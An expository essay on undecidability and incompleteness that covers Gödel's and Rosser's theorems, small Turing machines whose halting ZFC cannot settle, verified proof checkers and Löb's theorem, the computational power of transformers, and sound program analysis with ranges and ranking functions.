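If M halts, the first test eventually succeeds. If M never halts, then by assumption T proves this, and the second test eventually finds the proof. The second test never gives a wrong answer, because T is sound. But no algorithm decides halting, so the assumption is false, and some machine never halts although T does not prove it. T does not prove that this machine halts either, since that would be false. The statement that this machine never halts is therefore independent of T.

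Suppose an update runs this machine and sends the user's files away if the machine ever stops. The update is harmless because the machine never stops, but the installer can never prove that.

If T can neither prove nor disprove that M runs forever, then the statement is true. If M halted, its run would be finite, and writing the run out step by step would give a proof that it halts.

### Gödel's sentence and Rosser's improvement

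Gödel worked five years before Turing, so he could not start from the halting theorem. He assigned a number to every formula and every proof, which turns statements about proofs into statements about whole numbers. He then constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when T does not prove G.

A sentence cannot simply contain its own text, because it would have to be longer than itself. Gödel used a substitution instead. Take any formula with one blank in it, and let n be its number. If we write n in the blank, we get a complete sentence; call the number of that sentence sub(n). Now consider this formula:

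"T does not prove the sentence with number sub(__)."

This formula has a number too, say k. Writing k in the blank gives the sentence "T does not prove the sentence with number sub(k)". This sentence is G, and by definition its number is sub(k).

Suppose T proved G. A program could check that proof, and T contains enough arithmetic to reproduce the check, so T would also prove that a proof of G exists. That statement is the negation of G, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, which means G is true.

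Showing that T does not disprove G requires a stronger assumption. For each number 0, 1, 2 and so on, T might prove that the number does not encode a proof of G, yet also prove that some number does. Such a T would prove something false about whole numbers without contradicting itself. Gödel therefore assumed that T is ω-consistent, which by definition rules out this pattern.

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a sentence that T can neither prove nor disprove, assuming only ordinary consistency. Rosser's sentence R amounts to "for every proof of R, there is a proof of not-R with a smaller number". Suppose T proves R, with a proof numbered p. If T is consistent, no number below p encodes a proof of not-R, and T can verify this by checking each one. T then proves that R has a proof with no smaller-numbered proof of not-R, which is what not-R states. Now suppose instead that T proves not-R, with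 a proof numbered q. If T is consistent, no number up to q encodes a proof of R, and T can verify this too. T then proves that any proof of R would have a larger number than q, the number of a proof of not-R, so T proves R. Both cases contradict T's consistency.

### The second theorem

Let Con(T) be the statement that T is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove Con(T) if T is consistent, a program can recognise its axioms, and T contains enough arithmetic to carry out the reasoning about G. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for whole numbers, is more than strong enough.

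The proof reuses half of the argument about G. We showed that if T is consistent, then T does not prove G. That reasoning is about finite lists of symbols, and T can express all of it, so T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G in one more step. But a consistent T does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(T).

A system that proved its own consistency would give its users no reassurance, because an inconsistent set of axioms proves everything, including the statement that it is consistent. In fact, if someone finds a proof of Con(T) in a T that meets the theorem's other conditions, T is inconsistent.

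Stronger axioms can supply the missing proof. ZFC, for example, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, in a restricted version of the logic behind the proof checker Lean. But the second theorem applies to the stronger axioms too. Carneiro's proof will not do much to reassure anyone who doubts ZF, because it relies on principles at least as open to doubt.

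Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and that is a good reason to trust it. The theorem shows that if ZFC is consistent, its own axioms cannot prove that it is, but this is not evidence that ZFC is inconsistent.

### A machine that halts only if ZFC is inconsistent

We can write a program that lists everything ZFC proves and stops if it ever reaches a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Turned into a Turing machine, it halts exactly if ZFC is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever and ZFC cannot prove that it does. (To be sure that ZFC does not wrongly prove that the machine halts, we also have to assume that ZFC is sound about such statements.)

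Researchers have competed to build the smallest machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle. Yedidia's *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (2015) describes one with 340,943 states, and Yedidia and Aaronson's *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) reduces this to 7,910. The 7,910-state machine tests a statement about graphs devised by the logician Harvey Friedman, and the argument depends on a result for which Friedman has published no proof. It also assumes the consistency of axioms stronger than ZFC. Aaronson explained in *Three announcements* that Stefan O'Rear removed this assumption with a program that searches directly for contradictions.

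The later history below comes from BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* and, for September 2026, from BusyBeaverWiki's newsletter. It leaves out several intermediate machines.

| Date | States | Found by | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | None listed |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear | None listed |
| July 2023 | 745 | Johannes Riebel | None listed |
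| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade | None listed |
| 22 September 2026 | 387 | Mira, with GPT-6 Astra | None listed |
| 30 September 2026 | 256 | Mira | In progress, in Metamath |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, with ChatGPT | Rocq |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | Rocq |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq |

Formal proofs matter here because a machine with hundreds of states is hard to check by eye, and a single wrong entry in its table could make it search for something else. At the end of September, work was still under way on a proof for the 256-state machine in Metamath, a proof checker like Rocq. Two weeks later, Jeff Ketchersid used Claude to write a Rocq proof for its 254-state successor, and AI models also helped to write the Rocq proofs for the two machines after that. These proofs are about what the machines do and leave open whether ZFC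 is consistent.

Much of the reduction in size comes from searching a simpler set of axioms. Many of the machines leave out two axioms of ZFC, choice and regularity. This does not change the answer, because adding these two back cannot create a contradiction if the remaining axioms are consistent. A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) describes the axioms behind the 230-state machine as surprisingly "small", apparently a single pattern of axioms.

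If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the true value of BB(215). If it could, running the 215-state machine for that many steps would prove that the machine never halts. Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC's inability to prove these values begins at 20 states or fewer.

We can prove that ZFC cannot settle whether a certain machine halts, even though nobody can prove that a halting question is impossible to settle by any means. These facts are compatible because the proof assumes that ZFC is consistent, which implies that the machine runs forever. Anyone who accepts that assumption, which ZFC does not prove, has therefore settled the question.

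One set of axioms can settle whether a machine halts when another set cannot. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer reported a 192-state machine, found with GPT-6 Astra, that halts exactly if a different set theory called New Foundations is inconsistent. New Foundations, if consistent, cannot prove that this machine runs forever, but ZFC can, because it can prove that New Foundations is consistent.

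### The Riemann machine

According to BusyBeaverWiki, Joseph Shunia published a 120-state machine in September 2026 that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero, and it implies very precise estimates of how many primes lie below any number. Mathematicians have shown that the hypothesis is equivalent to claims about each whole number separately, so a simple machine can test it one number at a time.

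Jeffrey Lagarias published one of these in 2002. Let σ(n) be the sum of all the numbers that divide n, and let H be 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n,

σ(n) ≤ H + e^H × ln(H)

For n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. A program can therefore search for a counterexample, as with Goldbach's conjecture.

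On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct. Volunteers had compiled the library, confirmed with two separate tools that it proves the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis, and run the proof through several independent checkers. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

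So the 120-state machine never halts. Until November, it seemed to be in much the same position as the ZFC machines. Nobody expected it to halt or could prove that it would not. Some people wondered whether the hypothesis might be independent of the usual axioms.

The proof does not quite show that ZFC proves the hypothesis, because Lean's logic is stronger than ZFC. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that, in a language that covers all of ordinary arithmetic, Lean proves exactly the same statements as ZFC plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets too large for ZFC to prove they exist. The Lean proof therefore guarantees a proof from these extended axioms. Whether ZFC alone is enough depends on how much of Lean's extra strength the proof uses. The same question arises for the Rocq proof of BB(5), but according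 to BusyBeaverWiki, every technique used in that proof also works in ZF.

### Systems that certify their own reasoning

Nobody will read 17 million lines, so confidence in the Riemann proof depends on the programs that checked it. A few months earlier, on 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's official checker accepted. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traced the failure to a missing check in the program, not to a flaw in Lean's logic. A week-old version of a second, independently written checker also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug.

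Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, responded by looking for a checker that had been proved correct. Under his supervision, Claude wrote one, con-leche, and proved it correct. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that such a proof rules out coding errors like the one in July and also addresses worries about Lean's logic. Con-leche is written in Lean, and Lean's official checker has checked the proof, so this looks like a system certifying its own reasoning.

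Gödel's second theorem allows this proof because the proof is conditional. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) states that it assumes that the set theory in which Breitner and Claude interpret Lean's statements is consistent. Lean therefore proves that if this set theory is consistent, con-leche never accepts a proof of a falsehood. If Lean's logic is consistent, Lean cannot prove the same thing without such an assumption.

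The conditional proof is still very useful, because the errors people found in 2026 were programming mistakes, and a contradiction in set theory would be far more surprising. Compilers can have bugs too, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a proof, because proving that two checkers agree does not require proving that the axioms are consistent.

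A harder case is a system that has to rely on its own future conclusions. *Can Machines Design?* (Hein and Condat, 2018) proposes an engineering design program that can rewrite itself. It adapts Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which searches for proofs about its own code and changes it only after proving that changing it now will lead to better results than carrying on as before.

Suppose that such a program evaluates a new version of itself that will also act only on proofs. To infer that the new version's changes will be beneficial because it will have proved them so, the program needs the general principle "if the axioms prove a statement, the statement is true". Applied to the false statement 0 = 1, this principle implies that the axioms do not prove 0 = 1 and so are consistent. If the axioms are consistent, the program cannot prove this from them. In 1955 Martin Löb showed more generally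 that a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove.

Hein and Condat cite Schmidhuber's view that problems of self-reference are probably irrelevant in most practical applications. This is reasonable for many changes a program might make to itself. It can prove directly that a faster sorting routine gives the same results as the old one, or that a faster proof checker accepts exactly the same proofs. But if the new version would use stronger axioms, the old version cannot justify the change by proving them consistent, because it would then also have proved its own axioms consistent, which is impossible. Somebody has to accept the stronger axioms for other reasons.

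### Decidable problems with unprovable answers

Even when a problem is decidable, ZFC may be unable to prove some of the answers. One example, from the mathematics of quantum materials, concerns a square grid of particles. Each particle interacts with its neighbours, and each interaction has a lowest possible energy. The system is frustration-free if a single joint state gives every interaction its lowest energy. For instance, if each particle can point up or down and the energy is lowest when neighbours differ, the system is frustration-free because a chessboard pattern gives every pair its lowest energy.

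Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, studies whether a given pair of rules, one for horizontal neighbours and one for vertical neighbours, is frustration-free on grids of every size. A finite calculation can settle the question for any single size. If the rules fail on one grid, they also fail on all larger grids, which contain it. Checking larger and larger grids will therefore eventually reveal any system that is not frustration-free, but it can never confirm that a system is frustration-free at every size.

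Shiraishi proves that the problem is nevertheless decidable once we fix d, the number of basic states of each particle. The two rules are matrices with 2d⁴ entries in total. A system is frustration-free at a given size when these entries satisfy a certain set of polynomial equations, and all the sizes together give infinitely many equations. By a theorem of Hilbert's, some finite subset of these equations has the same solutions as the whole collection. That subset comes from finitely many grid sizes, so there is a size L(d) such that, whatever the two rules are, a system that is frustration-free at size L(d) is frustration-free at every size, and an algorithm can decide the problem by checking that one grid.

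Shiraishi then constructs a system that ZFC cannot prove to be frustration-free. The construction uses square tiles that may lie side by side only if their edges match. For any Turing machine, there is a finite set of such tiles that can cover the infinite plane if and only if the machine never halts. Shiraishi makes each tile a basic state of a particle and adds an energy penalty for neighbours that do not match. For a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the resulting system is frustration-free if and only if ZFC is consistent. So if ZFC is consistent, the system is frustration-free, but ZFC cannot prove it.

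The two results are compatible because Hilbert's theorem shows that a cutoff exists without giving its value. ZFC proves that there is a cutoff for the number of basic states in this system, but there is no particular number that it proves to be large enough. If there were, checking a grid of that size would complete the forbidden proof. No algorithm computes a valid L(d) for every d, and any valid cutoff grows at least roughly as fast as BB(n).

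An easier example is the problem "given any number n, is ZFC consistent?", which is decidable because the answer is the same for every n. Shiraishi's problem is less artificial because the differences between its instances matter. For certain fixed values of d, another question about the same systems, whether there is a gap between their lowest energy and all higher energies, is undecidable.

A proof that a problem is decidable may therefore not give an engineer a program to install. Suppose ZFC proved a particular program correct for every system with the same d as Shiraishi's. We could run the program on Shiraishi's system, get the answer "yes", and turn the run into a ZFC proof that the system is frustration-free. If ZFC is consistent, no such proof exists, so ZFC cannot prove any particular program correct, even though correct programs exist.

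## Checking whether an undecidability theorem applies to a given system

An undecidability theorem covers infinitely many questions and rules out only procedures that answer all of them correctly. Theorems about programs also assume unlimited memory and time. Real systems often don't meet all of these conditions, so an engineer who suspects that a problem is undecidable should check each one.

### Are there infinitely many instances?

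Suppose a railway wants to know whether its one signalling program will ever freeze after starting from its standard settings. No undecidability theorem prevents the railway from finding out, because the question is about a single instance.

Valmari (2013) points out in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* that no single program defeats every halting checker, because we can always add a line to a checker with the correct answer for that program. But the railway still has to find that answer first by studying the program.

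A question about a single program can have infinitely many instances. A web browser runs scripts from any website, so "does this browser freeze on this page?" has an instance for every possible page. An app store that accepts only files under 100 megabytes has finitely many possible apps to judge, but too many for anyone to list all the answers in a table, so it is more useful to treat the apps as an infinite family.

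An infinite family of questions may still be decidable, and sometimes nobody knows whether it is. One example is whether the digits of π contain a run of exactly x fives, a variant of the earlier question about runs of at least x. In 2022, Bagnara and colleagues knew of no algorithm that answers this for every x, and of no proof that such an algorithm can't exist.

### Is the memory limited?

A computer with a fixed amount of memory, like a Turing machine with a limited tape, has finitely many states. If it receives no input while it runs and nothing in it is random, then after as many steps as it has states, it has either halted or started to repeat itself. An algorithm can therefore decide, in principle, whether it halts.

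One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which gives 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A computer that had taken a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10³⁵. The obstacle to stepping through every state is time rather than memory, because a counter for one step per state would fit in a second kilobyte.

Analyzing the program's text instead of going through its states does not help in general. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* explains that checking finite-state programs from their source code is PSPACE-complete. The task is therefore among the hardest that a computer can do with a reasonable amount of memory, and every known general method can take exponential time. Adding one true-or-false variable makes a program only slightly longer but can double the number of states.

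The argument with contrary also works when memory is limited. Suppose a checker for all one-kilobyte programs could itself run in one kilobyte, with enough room left for the text of contrary. We could then use the checker to build contrary as a one-kilobyte program, and the checker would be wrong about contrary. A perfect checker therefore needs more memory than the programs it checks.

Some people conclude from the finite-state argument that undecidability has nothing to do with real computers. The blog post *Coping with Undecidability* quotes the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who objects to the Turing machine's infinite tape and calls the halting problem "meaningless, as stated". It also quotes Scott Aaronson's reply that if M is a machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory, "M never halts" is meaningful because it is a prediction about an actual program and could turn out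 to be false. This is a good answer to Zeilberger's wording, but it doesn't address the more practical objection that every real computer has finite memory.

Halting is decidable in principle for a real computer because its memory is finite, but going through all the possible states is already infeasible at one kilobyte. A program that counts upwards forever will also stop on a laptop, because it crashes when the number fills the memory. But a programmer who asks whether the loop ends usually wants to know what would happen on any computer with enough memory to run it. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that infinite memory was essential to his theoretical arguments, and that one could regard real computers as practical versions of his machines.

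The model with unlimited memory is the better guide when a system's memory is large or can grow, as when a program rents more storage as needed. Under this model, buying a bigger computer cannot give engineers a checker that is right about every program. The model with finite memory is better for small devices. A lift controller with 30 bits of memory has about a billion states, and a laptop can go through them all in minutes.

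Unlimited memory does not always make a problem undecidable. Suppose a program has a few true-or-false variables and an unlimited stack, a store from which it can remove only the item it added last. It has infinitely many possible states, but an algorithm can still decide many questions about it, including whether it halts. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* points out that two such programs can imitate a Turing machine if they communicate. One stack holds the tape to the left of the head and the other holds the tape to the right.

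### Is there a time limit?

We can decide whether a program halts within n steps by running it for n steps. We can even decide whether it does so on every input, because a Turing machine can read at most n symbols in n steps, which leaves finitely many cases to try.

These cases may still be too numerous. A drone whose battery lasts half an hour and whose program takes 100 sensor readings a second takes 180,000 readings per flight. Simulating one flight is easy. But even if each reading is only a yes or a no, there are 2¹⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible flights. (The same difficulty arose for planning with a fixed horizon.)

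No general method can tell whether a program halts within n steps much faster than running it for n steps. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* sketches a proof. Suppose a checker could always give the answer in slightly fewer than n steps. We could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text, stops at once if the answer is "no", and loops n times if the answer is "yes". The checker would be wrong either way. Particular programs can often be checked much faster, for example by noticing that a loop counts down from ten.

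The limit on how many steps to check should come from the system itself, as when a battery limits how long a device can run. For a server that has to run for years, checking the first thousand steps shows only that nothing goes wrong in those steps.

### Must the answer always be right?

A procedure that is right about almost all programs would not contradict the halting theorem. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) gives one for a common type of Turing machine, whose tape has a left end where the head starts. If the head moves off that end, the computation stops but does not count as halting. The algorithm runs an n-state machine until it halts, falls off the tape or returns to a state it has already been in, which takes at most n steps. Either of the first two outcomes settles whether the machine halts, and the share of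 machines that reach one of them approaches 100% as n grows.

This works because a random machine with a huge number of states almost always enters a new state at each of its early steps. The rule for a new state is as likely to move the head left as right, so the head moves as if by coin tosses. The head falls off the tape at the first step in half of the machines, within three steps in about five-eighths, and within a hundred steps in about 92%. A head that moves at random eventually falls off with probability 1, and if the machine has enough states, this almost always happens before any state repeats.

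The algorithm succeeds because nearly all of these machines crash by running off the end of the tape before doing anything interesting. If the tape is endless in both directions, this can't happen and the argument fails. In that case, Hamkins and Miasnikov could settle only about 13.5% of machines, the ones whose tables contain no instruction to halt. Whether an algorithm can settle almost all two-way machines was still an open question in 2015 (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*).

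The result also depends on how we count machines. *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines* (Rybalov, 2017) covers only machines whose tables do not mention high-numbered states near the beginning. Every machine has an equivalent of this kind, but no algorithm decides halting for almost all of them, even with a one-way tape. For the machines that Hamkins and Miasnikov studied, *Generic complexity of undecidable problems* (Myasnikov and Rybalov, 2008) showed that no algorithm for halting has a failure rate that shrinks exponentially fast as the machines grow.

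Valmari invents a programming language, SpaciousC++, to show that such percentages can mean very little. A program in this language runs as ordinary C++ if the first half of its text consists of spaces, and otherwise halts at once. Almost all SpaciousC++ programs therefore halt, and a checker can recognise them by counting spaces. But we can write any C++ program in this language by putting enough spaces in front of it, so the programs that people care about are as hard to check as they are in C++.

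Bienvenu and colleagues avoid such tricks by studying languages in which the shortest program for any given output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest one in any other language. They prove that, for these languages, every algorithm for deciding halting fails on a share of programs that does not shrink to zero as the programs get longer.

The proof depends on how much information a single number can hold. If we knew exactly how many programs of up to 1,000 bits halt, we could run them all side by side until that many had stopped, and we would know that the rest never will. This number has only about 1,000 binary digits, and it cannot be compressed by more than a fixed number of bits, however large we make the size limit. If an algorithm's share of failures shrank to zero, counting its "yes" answers would give a closer and closer estimate of the number, and a short correction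 would supply the rest. The algorithm and the correction together would then describe the number in fewer bits than the compression limit allows.

These theorems apply to programs picked at random, but people don't write programs at random. An engineer therefore can't use the theorems to predict how often a checker will fail on real code, and can only find out by testing it. A low failure rate also gives little protection against an attacker, who can search for a program that the checker gets wrong.

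### Do randomness, quantum computing or learning help?

No program that tosses coins can answer every halting question correctly with probability at least ⅔. If one could, an ordinary program could simulate it on all possible sequences of tosses, a little further each time, and add up the probabilities of those that lead to "yes" and those that lead to "no". Only the total for the correct answer would eventually pass ½, so the ordinary program would decide halting, which is impossible. Bienvenu and colleagues show that their result about the share of failures also holds for algorithms that toss coins.

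This argument assumes a fair coin. If the digits of a coin's exact chance of landing heads encoded the answers to all halting questions, the coin would be more powerful, because we could estimate more and more of those digits by tossing it. Nobody knows how to make or find such a coin.

Quantum computers do not help with undecidable problems. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one by storing a number for every combination of values that its quantum bits can take. Fifty quantum bits have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so the simulation soon becomes impractical, but it can reproduce any finite quantum computation as accurately as we like. So if a quantum computer could decide halting, an ordinary one could too. Quantum computers may disprove a stronger thesis, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process without taking enormously longer.

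A trained neural network is a program, and the procedure that trains it is an algorithm. Training it on the correct answers to a million halting questions gives it no more information than a finite table of those answers would. A system that never stops learning can do slightly better by guessing that a program runs forever and changing its guess if the program stops. Its guess about each program eventually becomes correct and stays correct, but no general method can determine when a guess of "runs forever" is final.

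Learning also leads to uncomputable problems. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) studies learners that see examples from an unknown language and must produce new ones. In several versions of the task, no algorithm can compute a bound on how many examples the learner needs, because the bound could be used to calculate how long to run a Turing machine before concluding that it will never halt.

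### What hypercomputation would need from physics

Hypercomputation means computing something that no Turing machine can. A machine that does each step in half the time of the one before would be an example. In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi propose using a rotating black hole. A computer stays outside and runs the program while an observer travels into the hole. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, the computer has an endless future, but the observer needs only a finite time, by their own clock, to reach a point from which all of that future lies in the past. The computer sends a signal if the program halts, so if none has arrived by that point, the program runs forever. Etesi and Németi argue that the observer could survive to learn the answer.

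They distinguish three meanings of "computable": by a mathematical algorithm, by an idealised device that obeys one particular physical theory, and by a device that is possible given everything we know about our universe. They claim only that some functions are computable in the second sense but not in the first. They leave the third sense aside and acknowledge that most functions a Turing machine can compute are not computable in it, for example because the universe may not last long enough.

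An engineer needs the third kind. The computer outside the black hole would have to run forever without breaking down or running out of memory or energy. The black hole would have to last forever too, but quantum theory predicts that black holes slowly evaporate. Even if somebody offered a working device, its users would have no general way to test its claims that programs run forever, though they could confirm a "halts" answer by running the program until it stopped.

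### The computational power of transformers

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that read a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and produce the next one. Producing one token takes a limited number of calculations, but the model also reads the tokens it has already produced, so its written reasoning can serve as a Turing machine's tape. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that the earliest proofs that transformers can imitate any Turing machine in this way needed numbers whose precision grew with input length.

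Li and Wang (2025) removed that requirement in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*. Their transformer has access only to the last s tokens, its context window, which holds the contents of the tape. Each time the model runs, it reads the oldest token in the window and writes a new one at the end, and the oldest token drops out. The tape therefore cycles through the window, and the model changes a symbol by writing a different one when that symbol's turn comes. Imitating t steps of a machine that uses s squares takes roughly t × s tokens, because a single step may require cycling through the whole tape.

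Li and Wang proved that, up to constant factors, a transformer of fixed size with a window of s tokens can decide the same problems as a Turing machine whose memory is s squares of tape. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* shows that both the window and the written reasoning can be shorter if the model carries out several of the machine's steps internally for each token.

If the window has a fixed length, the earlier argument about limited memory applies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens, there are 10^5,000,000 possible windows, so a model that always picks the most likely next token must eventually stop or start repeating itself.

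Limited precision causes a separate problem. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that no single transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even with written reasoning. The rounded numbers that mark each token's position eventually repeat, and the weight that the model gives to a token can round down to zero. Exact numbers would not entirely solve this. In a prompt of n tokens, changing any one token except the last changes the model's output scores by at most

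C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where L is the number of layers and C is a constant for that model. This shrinks towards zero as the prompt grows, so the model becomes less and less sensitive to a single digit that may change the correct answer.

This is consistent with Li and Wang's result, because their construction adjusts the position markers as the window gets longer, while Qiao and colleagues fix the whole model in advance. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) study an intermediate case in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. They use realistic rounding but let the model's size grow slowly with the number of steps it has to imitate. By their calculation, a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

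These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by systematic search. Models that kept all their written reasoning failed once it grew too long, while models of the same size that regularly replaced that reasoning with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles.

An external memory removes the limit of the context window. Qiao and colleagues prove that a finite-precision transformer can imitate any Turing machine if it runs in a loop with an unlimited memory and a few simple tools for reading and changing that memory. They tested a similar arrangement, in which the language model GLM4.5-air chose and carried out one operation at a time, on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. Accuracy rose from 73% to 83% overall, and by 35 percentage points on the longest expressions.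 On short expressions, the arrangement sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, since each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

If an agent has unlimited memory and can run any program it is given, some questions about it are undecidable. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every task, whether the agent will finish.

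## Procedures that may answer "don't know"

No algorithm can answer every instance of an undecidable problem correctly, but an algorithm can answer some instances correctly and reply "don't know" to the rest. For example, a halting checker could run a program for a minute and answer "halts" if the program stops, "runs forever" if it returns to an earlier configuration, and "don't know" otherwise.

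A tool that always replies "don't know" never makes a mistake, so what matters is how many instances a tool can settle.

### Missed faults, false alarms and silence

Suppose that a program contains 1,000 divisions, and 3 of them can divide by zero. A checking tool proves that 900 are safe and finds one definite fault. It cannot settle the other 99, which include the remaining two faults. The tool's designer has to choose what it does with those 99:

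| Treatment of the 99 unsettled divisions | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Print nothing about them | 2 | 0 |
| Report them all as faults | 0 | 97 |
| List them separately as "don't know" | 0 | 0, but a person has to check 99 divisions |

Bagnara and colleagues point out that several tools for checking coding rules never answer "don't know", because they cannot detect which cases they have failed to settle. Such a tool is suitable for safety or security work only if it reports all of these cases as faults, but too many false alarms make it less effective.

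A sound analyser never declares a faulty program safe, though it may raise false alarms or answer "don't know". In the example, the tool is sound if it reports the 99 unsettled cases, either as faults or in a separate list. A separate list is more useful because the definite fault stands out. Either way, somebody has to check all 99, and people who keep finding nothing wrong may stop checking carefully. A better method might leave only 10 unsettled, but no method can settle every case in every program, because whether a program will divide by zero is undecidable.

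### Replacing exact values with ranges

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is a common way to build a sound analyser. Instead of running a program on one input at a time, the tool works out a simple description of all the values that each variable might take. The simplest description is a range. Here is a loop that contains a division:

```
i = 0
while i < 10:
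    y = 100 / (i + 1)
    i = i + 1
```

The tool starts with i = 0 and follows the loop. Each time it returns to the test, it widens the range of i to include the new values.

| Round | i at the test | i inside the loop | i after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 11 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 9 | 1 to 10 |

After round 11 the range at the test stops growing, so it covers every value i can have there. Inside the loop i is between 0 and 9, so the divisor i + 1 is between 1 and 10 and never zero. The search for BB(5) used the same kind of argument to prove that some machines never halt.

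If the limit were a billion instead of 10, the tool would need a billion rounds, and without any limit it would never finish. Tools therefore replace an upper bound with infinity when it keeps rising. The test i < 10 then cuts the range back to 0 to 9 inside the loop, and one more round recovers the exact result. A bound of infinity cannot rise further, so the analysis always finishes, even when the program runs forever.

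Ranges fail on this loop:

```
x = 1
while True:
    y = 10 / x
    x = -x
```

The variable x is always 1 or −1, so the division is safe. But the smallest range that contains both values is −1 to 1, which also contains 0, so the tool raises a false alarm. A range can include values that never occur, but it always includes every value that does, so we can trust the tool when it reports that a division is safe.

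We could fix this case by letting the tool store short lists of values, such as "1 or −1". It would still fail on a program that raises two counters x and y together without limit and divides by x − y + 1. The divisor is always 1, but a tool that stores facts about x and y separately cannot establish that they are equal. Some tools also track the differences between variables, which takes more time. Each refinement lets a tool settle more programs, but some always remain unsettled.

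### Proving that a loop ends

Knowing the range of a variable is often not enough to show that a loop ends. A ranking function can show this. It is a quantity that falls at every pass through the loop and cannot fall forever. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers has an easy one:

```
while b > 0:
    a, b = b, a % b      # a % b is the remainder of a divided by b
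```

If a starts at 48 and b at 18, b takes the values 18, 12, 6 and 0. Each new b is the remainder from dividing by the old b, so it is always smaller. Since b is a whole number and never drops below 0, the loop ends after at most as many passes as the starting value of b. This proves that the program stops on infinitely many inputs, and we don't have to run it on any of them.

A loop can always end and still have no ranking function of this simple type:

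```
while x > 0:
    if y > 0:
        y = y - 1
    else:
        x = x - 1
        y = read_number()      # any whole number from 0 upwards
```

Suppose some whole number r, calculated from x and y, fell at every pass and never went below 0. When x = 1 and y = k, the loop has k + 1 passes left, so r must be at least k + 1. When x = 2 and y = 0, the next pass can lead to x = 1 with any value of k, so r would have to be larger than every whole number, which is impossible.

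We can still prove that the loop ends if we rank the pairs (x, y) as a dictionary ranks words, by x first and then by y. Every pass leads to an earlier pair. This cannot continue forever, because x can fall only finitely many times, and between those falls y can fall only finitely many times. A tool that looks only for a single number that falls on every pass would answer "don't know" here, but one that also tries pairs would succeed.

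The Collatz problem defeats both:

```
while n > 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    else:
        n = 3 * n + 1
```

If the Collatz conjecture is true, the number of passes remaining is a ranking function for this loop. But using it in a proof requires showing that this number is finite for every n, which is the conjecture itself. In general, the difficulty is finding a ranking function and proving that it works. No algorithm can confirm every program that halts on all inputs, so every sound tool fails to prove termination for some loops that always end.

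### When guessing pays

SV-COMP is an annual competition for tools that check programs. In its termination category, a tool has 15 minutes of processor time to determine whether a program in the language C ends on every possible input. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, give the scoring:

| Answer | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Terminates" | +2 | −32 |
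| "Can run forever" | +1, if another program confirms the evidence | −16 |
| "Don't know" | 0 | 0 |
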